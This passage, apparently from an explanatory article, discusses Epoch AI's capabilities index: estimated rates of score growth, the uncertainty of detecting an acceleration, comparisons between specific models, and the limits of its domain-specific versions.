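It can also show changes in the pace of progress. Epoch estimates that scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch analysis divided the record by date instead, and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

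These results make an acceleration likely, but its size and date are uncertain. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, they got a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they found a 1.95-fold increase in pace, just under their twofold threshold. A change in training could also have affected both measures. Companies began to train models much more heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, so scores may have sped up more than ability at other work.

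If scores had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's, they would have reached about 168 when Fable 5.2 came out. Fable scored six points higher. Epoch notes that AI's contributions to AI research might explain the difference, but that Fable is just one data point. Less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra had already scored eight points more, a gain that would take about seven months at the usual rate.

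The line can also hide large differences between models. Epoch puts Sol at 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, with ranges that almost completely overlap. But on ARC-AGI-3's official harness that July, Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol. ARC-AGI-3 isn't in the index, so neither result affected the line. Including it would have moved the two models apart only slightly, because it would have been one more benchmark among 59.

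Epoch publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does about as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. These versions can show that one company's models are unusually good at mathematics, or that a model has made a sudden jump. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation scales every version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software over several years.
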